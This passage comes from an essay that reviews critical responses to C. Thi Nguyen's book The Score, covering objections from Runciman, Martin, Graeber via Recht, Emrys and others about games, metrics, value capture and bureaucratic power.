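Nguyen tells Prospect that he couldn't have worked out his theory of games in a popular book, because he needed to be technical. But he used to be a creative writer, and he normally argues by making a point and then telling a story that supports it.

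The book's stories sometimes improve the argument. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen uses his own climbing to illustrate the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people try out a goal and take interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them. The article mentions only the period when climbing grades made him miserable. The book adds the earlier years, when the same grades helped him, so the grades alone can't explain why he later became miserable.

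But the opening chapter leaves out some of the article's caution. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen says he first tried to explain the harm as a loss of autonomy. He gave up that version because everyone gets values from other people, and because many people choose to be captured, as when they buy a Fitbit so that the step count will motivate them. He remains undecided about autonomy, and argues instead that standard values fit people badly, whether or not they agreed to them.

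In the book, Nguyen returns to the language of control. He cites Thomas Hobbes for the idea that whoever defines success and failure for people can control them from the inside, and his subtitle refers to "somebody else's game". This makes it sound as though people would be safe if they set their own targets.

The article gives a counterexample, slightly fictionalized from Nguyen's own experience. Humanities professors at his university united to resist budget cuts and agreed on targets of 5 percent more faculty positions and, over a longer period, a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color. Nguyen also wanted to hire people who did creative work and had a wider range of intellectual interests. The group couldn't turn these goals into targets because it had no simple way to track them over the years as its representatives changed. He calls this value swamping. Nobody imposed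 the targets on the group, but they still left out much of what he cared about.

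## How did reviewers judge the book, and do their objections hold?

Most of the big newspapers and magazines liked *The Score* a great deal. In *Why Keeping Score Isn't Fun Anymore* (2026), a New York Times piece that is partly a profile of Nguyen, Jennifer Szalai found the book so exuberant and readable that its seriousness almost surprised her. She also highlighted his suggestion that conspiracy theories like QAnon are satisfying because they resemble games. In his view, connecting the dots is just hard enough to give believers a pleasant sense of control.

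Becca Rothfeld called Nguyen "brilliant and wildly original" in her Washington Post review, *A Philosopher's Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (2026). She thought the comparison of games with institutional metrics was the book's high point, but that his remarks on games would make the book worth reading even without that comparison.

Tim Clare's Guardian review (2026) begins with a holiday he spent repeating the same 30-second Japanese lesson on Duolingo for points, ignoring his family and learning nothing. He valued Nguyen's idea of "objectivity laundering", in which officials choose which numbers to promote and then present their decisions as the objective result of those numbers.

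In his New Yorker essay *Is Life a Game?*, Joshua Rothman was most interested in what games teach about goals and purposes. Nguyen declines to name a single meaning of life, although the magazine's one-line summary of the essay credits him with arguing that play is the meaning of life. That claim is closer to the view of Bernard Suits, who imagined a utopia where technology had solved every practical problem and people could only play games or be bored.

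Stuart Jeffries gave the book five stars in the Financial Times but doubted that it would change much. In the extracts Penguin Random House chose for its page on the book, he suspects that scoring systems will go on eviscerating people's values. Nguyen hardly disagrees, and on the Tanner Humanities Center's podcast he describes his two endings as "medium-pessimistic" and "extremely pessimistic".

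Simon Ings gave The Score four stars in the Telegraph, calling it part polemic and part philosophical inquiry, and thought Nguyen's roundabout approach was skilfully planned. Kirkus Reviews found the book engaging and irreverent but sometimes "heady to the point of headachy". The publisher also quotes a Harper's critic who loved the passages about yo-yoing and would happily read a whole book of them, but the extract doesn't include the critic's opinion of the rest.

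### Are games and metrics really so different?

The political theorist David Runciman was more critical. In a London Review of Books review quoted in Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026), he finds the split between liberating games and oppressive metrics too binary. He argues that both effects come from the arbitrariness of the rules.

"Arbitrary" has two meanings here. In bridge, a trick in hearts earns 30 points and a trick in clubs earns 20, and these values can't be correct or incorrect. A university's choice to track graduation rates is also somewhat arbitrary, since it could have tracked something else. But the rate is supposed to measure how well the university is doing, so it can mislead people in a way that bridge points can't.

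On the Tanner podcast, Nguyen also says there is no "obvious, clear binary distinction" between work and play, and that work becomes more like play as people gain control over what they do. This is a good answer to Runciman, but the book sometimes reads as if Nguyen were drawing a sharp line. Rothfeld quotes passages in which metrics "enforce a centralized view of the world" while games offer a "splintered, de-centralized" form of life.

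Making control the difference also creates a problem, because John and Shelley, the couple who skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, could have taken off their Fitbits at any time. Nguyen's answer is in passages Henderson quotes on "reflective control", the ability to choose and revise one's values in light of everything else one cares about. Nguyen writes that metrics discourage this because people who accept them become instantly comprehensible to others and get ready-made justifications. So people need to keep asking whether they should quit, as well as being able to.

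That fits the step count, which everybody understands. But a climbing grade or a chess rating offers the same kind of recognition within a smaller group, so some games must carry some of the same danger. Runciman seems right that "game" and "metric" are poor labels for the safe and dangerous kinds of score. Nguyen's explanation still holds, but the difference it describes is one of degree.

Adam, a member of Henderson's book club, has found nearly all games excruciatingly boring since childhood. He says being stuck in a party game feels as horrible as working in a bureaucracy run on metrics. He first complained that Nguyen hadn't supported the distinction between games and metrics, but withdrew the criticism after reading further. He still dislikes games, but he accepts that players can adjust the rules and that games affect few people.

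Runciman's other objection is that the scores Nguyen distrusts often break the private codes of "self-serving professors, bishops and dukes". University rankings, he says, "are corrupting because they are useful". Nguyen accepts much of this. In a February 2026 talk, he said that institutional measurements are often essential for equity, detecting discrimination and preventing corruption, according to the Tanner Humanities Center's *Thi Nguyen on gamification, scoring systems, and value capture* (2026). He makes a similar concession in his chapter on transparency.

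But Nguyen gives this benefit too little weight in his favorite example, the law schools. As Clare notes, applicants used to rely on promotional material and insider gossip. Those with lawyers in the family could probably find out which school suited them, but the rest had only the brochures. Nguyen counts the schools' old variety of missions as a loss, but it was worth less to applicants who had no good way of learning about it.

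Runciman also points out that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman grew up playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, which Nguyen praises for letting players reinvent themselves. Three billionaires are weak evidence about a game that millions of people play, and Nguyen doesn't claim that games make everyone kind. Kirkus Reviews notes that he calls the sort of gamer who has to win every time "just evil". Still, the example is a fair reason not to assume that people who try out many identities will choose a good one.

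Nguyen ends by urging readers to stop networking and take an interest in other people's odd obsessions, such as ferns or zoning law. Runciman replies that he wouldn't want to go to a party where people did that. His objection is a matter of taste, and Nguyen's own principles allow for such differences.

### When is a number a score?

W. Eric Martin, a board-game journalist, thinks Nguyen defines scoring systems too broadly. A scoring system is supposed to deliver an official verdict, and Martin asks whether a list of countries' GDPs does that, and whether a week's box-office figures are more than a list. He would say that people often treat metrics as if they were scoring systems.

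Nguyen and Martin disagree less than they seem to. Nguyen writes that metrics "function as" scoring systems, and he defines a scoring system as a social process. Box-office figures are just a list until a studio uses them to decide which films succeeded. Martin's wording is clearer, though, because it attributes the verdict to the people who use the number, and they can stop using it that way.

Martin's own examples show that people can disregard some metrics but not others. He used to race through the easiest Duolingo lessons just before midnight to extend his streak, which he could have stopped doing whenever he liked. When he set up his site, Board Game Beat, he decided to avoid most social media because he disliked how it makes people care about subscriber numbers and likes. But his low opinion of grades won't persuade a college to admit his son, who is in high school, because the college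 decides how much grades count.

Martin also disputes a claim about his own field. BoardGameGeek is a website where people review board games and rate them from 1 to 10, and it ranks every game by a single score. Nguyen calls it the best technological implementation of rankings he has seen, and he thinks most serious users give little weight to the overall ranking. Martin strongly disagrees. He cites the many notes users have sent him, and he points out that publishers print a game's rank in their advertisements.

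Neither Nguyen nor Martin has counted how many serious users care about the ranking. People who write in about a ranking are likely to be the ones who care about it, so Martin's notes can't show what most serious users think. The advertisements are better evidence, since publishers would have little reason to print a rank that didn't help sell games. Even if Nguyen is right about the serious users, the ranking evidently matters to a lot of other people. That weakens his use of the site as a model, because its users can see most of the data behind a ranking and write whatever they like beside it, yet publishers still advertise the single number.

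Martin's complaint about length is harder to answer. He says Nguyen repeats examples, takes a long time to reach his points and spends 150 pages on metrics, so that the book resembles a decent article blown up to book length. Kirsten Sanders, a theologian who loved the book, also wanted tighter editing, but for nearly the opposite reason. She writes in Mere Orthodoxy that so many good ideas came at once that she lost the main thread, and she wished Nguyen had written two books. In *The Score, Book Review*, Mark Wilson, another board-game reviewer, calls the book excellent but a bit dry at times, and warns that the examples can feel oblique to people who don't share Nguyen's hobbies. The complaint about editing seems fair, but "an article blown up" seems unfair to a book that draws on at least five earlier pieces.

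### Is force the real difference?

Several critics think Nguyen says too little about power. The review site Book Marks quotes one who calls the book a sustained celebration of a "privileged society". Nguyen partly grants this, saying on the Tanner podcast that academics like him have had "the luck, the privilege, and the power" to wander among careers until they found one whose incentives suited them. Most people can't do this, which limits how many can follow his advice to choose their own scoring systems.

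In *Only One Company Makes the Game Monopoly* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht admires how Nguyen explains the academic study of institutions, but argues that the anarchist anthropologist David Graeber had already solved Nguyen's puzzle in *The Utopia of Rules* (2015).

Graeber says that games and bureaucracies both promise fairness, because everyone follows the same written rules and can see how the outcome came about. The main difference, he argues, is structural violence, by which he means pervasive inequality "ultimately backed up by the threat of physical harm". Even banks and nursing homes, which may not look violent, allocate resources under property laws that the state enforces, in the end, by sending uniformed people willing to hit others with sticks.

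Force also affects who has to understand whom. The threat "Cross this line and I'll shoot" works the same way whoever is approaching, so the person with the gun doesn't need to know anything about them. The people under threat have to think hard about what the powerful will do next, an effort Graeber calls interpretive labor. Bureaucratic rules spare the people at the top this effort, which in his view is why dealing with a bureaucracy makes intelligent people act like idiots.

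The philosophy rankings are a hard case for this theory, because nobody forces philosophers to use them. A defender of Graeber could answer that the rankings affect people's livelihoods. A New Yorker article reports a professor's remark that it isn't unusual for departments to consider them when hiring, because the right philosopher could make a department dominant in Chinese philosophy or Nietzsche. But the rankings have this influence only because philosophers already take them seriously. And if anything that affects someone's income counts as structural violence, then so does a publisher's rejection of a novel, and the theory no longer explains what is special about bureaucracy.

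Grades fit Graeber's argument much better. A student has to work out what each teacher wants, while an admissions officer can reject the student knowing nothing about them but a number. The student can't opt out without serious consequences. Nguyen says as much, but his explanation is mostly about information. Teachers' comments are hard to understand out of context, so distant officials rely on grades. Graeber adds that the officials have little need to learn more, because they don't suffer when they misunderstand.

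These two explanations lead to different predictions about a small college where the dean has time to read every teacher's comments. If the problem is mainly information, the dean should rely less on grades, but if it is mainly power, she may ignore the comments altogether.

Even with grades, force explains only why students comply. Of two students who face the same penalties, one may treat grades as a nuisance on the way to a degree while the other comes to care about nothing else. Only the second is a case of value capture, so Graeber hadn't already solved Nguyen's problem. But if, as Nguyen argues, the main difference is that people can walk away from a game, Graeber does help explain why they can't walk away from a metric. Often the reason is that another person controls something they need.

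Recht also complains that the scored games Nguyen celebrates make it harder to imagine other ways of running society. Graeber thought their elaborate scoring systems strengthen the feeling that accounting is part of reality itself. Nguyen thinks players can learn the opposite lesson when they switch games or invent house rules. Both effects seem possible, and which one occurs probably depends on whether players get to change the rules.

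### What standardization is good for

Ruthanna Emrys, reviewing the book in Reactor, likes it very much but thinks Nguyen is a bit dismissive of how much power people get from standardization. Emrys, a novelist, used to develop metrics for the US government to check whether new technologies did what their sellers claimed. Without such checks, she writes, officials buy things based on sales pitches. She also knows the limits of measurement from her own work. One of her projects never produced a solid measurement, though she is fairly sure that one of the products eventually saved many lives.

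Nguyen has a partial reply. He says on the Tanner podcast that metrics are very useful for fast communication between distant people, and that he objects to treating them as complete accounts of what matters. He grants the benefit there without saying how to weigh it. Mere Orthodoxy describes his example of a public health campaign to reduce saturated fat. The campaign might lengthen lives, but it wouldn't count the loss of cooking traditions built on butter and cheese, or of the pleasure families take in them. A perfect cheese, he writes, is "glorious in the mouth, but invisible in the language of bureaucracy". The example shows that the campaign leaves something out, but not that it is a mistake, because the extra years of life might be worth more than those traditions and pleasures.

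Emrys also objects to Nguyen's description of the printing press as mainly a tool for "centralizing the power of official speech". Printing sometimes had that effect, she says, but it also helped heretics and revolutionaries spread ideas and start movements. She seems right, since the Protestant Reformation spread through cheap pamphlets that the Church tried to suppress.

Her point about print also applies to data, which Nguyen argues has a built-in politics that favors central control and surveillance. Adam, the reader who dislikes games, works with databases, and this argument largely convinced him that computers always favor people who want such control. Emrys's old job is a counterexample, because she collected numbers so that buyers could catch powerful sellers in a lie. A technology may make central control easier and still give opponents of that control something they badly need.

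Boris Smus highly recommends the book in his notes, *The Score by C. Thi Nguyen*, but he dislikes the Four Horsemen of Bureaucracy. He thinks they overlap, that Nguyen chose four of them to fit the name, and that the idea feels "bolted on". The biblical horsemen bring catastrophe, whereas Nguyen's describe trade-offs. Smus is right about the name, and Nguyen would probably agree about the trade-offs. Nguyen tells *Prospect* that many philosophers want things to be all good or all bad, while engineers understand trade-offs at once because they are always balancing cost against reliability.

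In Smus's version, an institution gets Scale just by combining the other three forces. This overlap would matter more if it undermined Nguyen's claim that games tend to keep Scale and Control from setting the purpose of play. Chess suggests that the claim can still hold. It has strict rules, interchangeable pieces and players all over the world, but nobody decides for all of them why they should play. Control over the purpose can therefore be absent even when the other three forces are present, and Nguyen's argument may depend mainly on that kind of control.

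### The promise in the subtitle

Reviewers noticed that *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* sounds like the title of a self-help book. Rothfeld thought its "whiff of self-help and didacticism" undersold a profound book. Martin had the opposite worry, that buyers would expect instructions and find Nguyen admitting that he has no great answer.

Scott Black, who interviewed Nguyen for the Tanner podcast, guessed that the publisher had decided to market the book as self-help. Nguyen didn't reject the label. He said academics look down on self-help, but philosophy has always tried to help people, and he took up philosophy himself because he wanted to know what to do with his life. This reply answers Rothfeld's objection better than Martin's. A book can help people without telling them how to stop doing something, and Nguyen mostly hopes to shake their assumption that an institution's score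 measures what is valuable in their lives.

Nguyen has some evidence of success. Readers have written to him about the book, including a medical school administrator who had been proud of the metrics they imposed but now felt uneasy about them. He found this very satisfying, though he doesn't mention whether the administrator changed the metrics.
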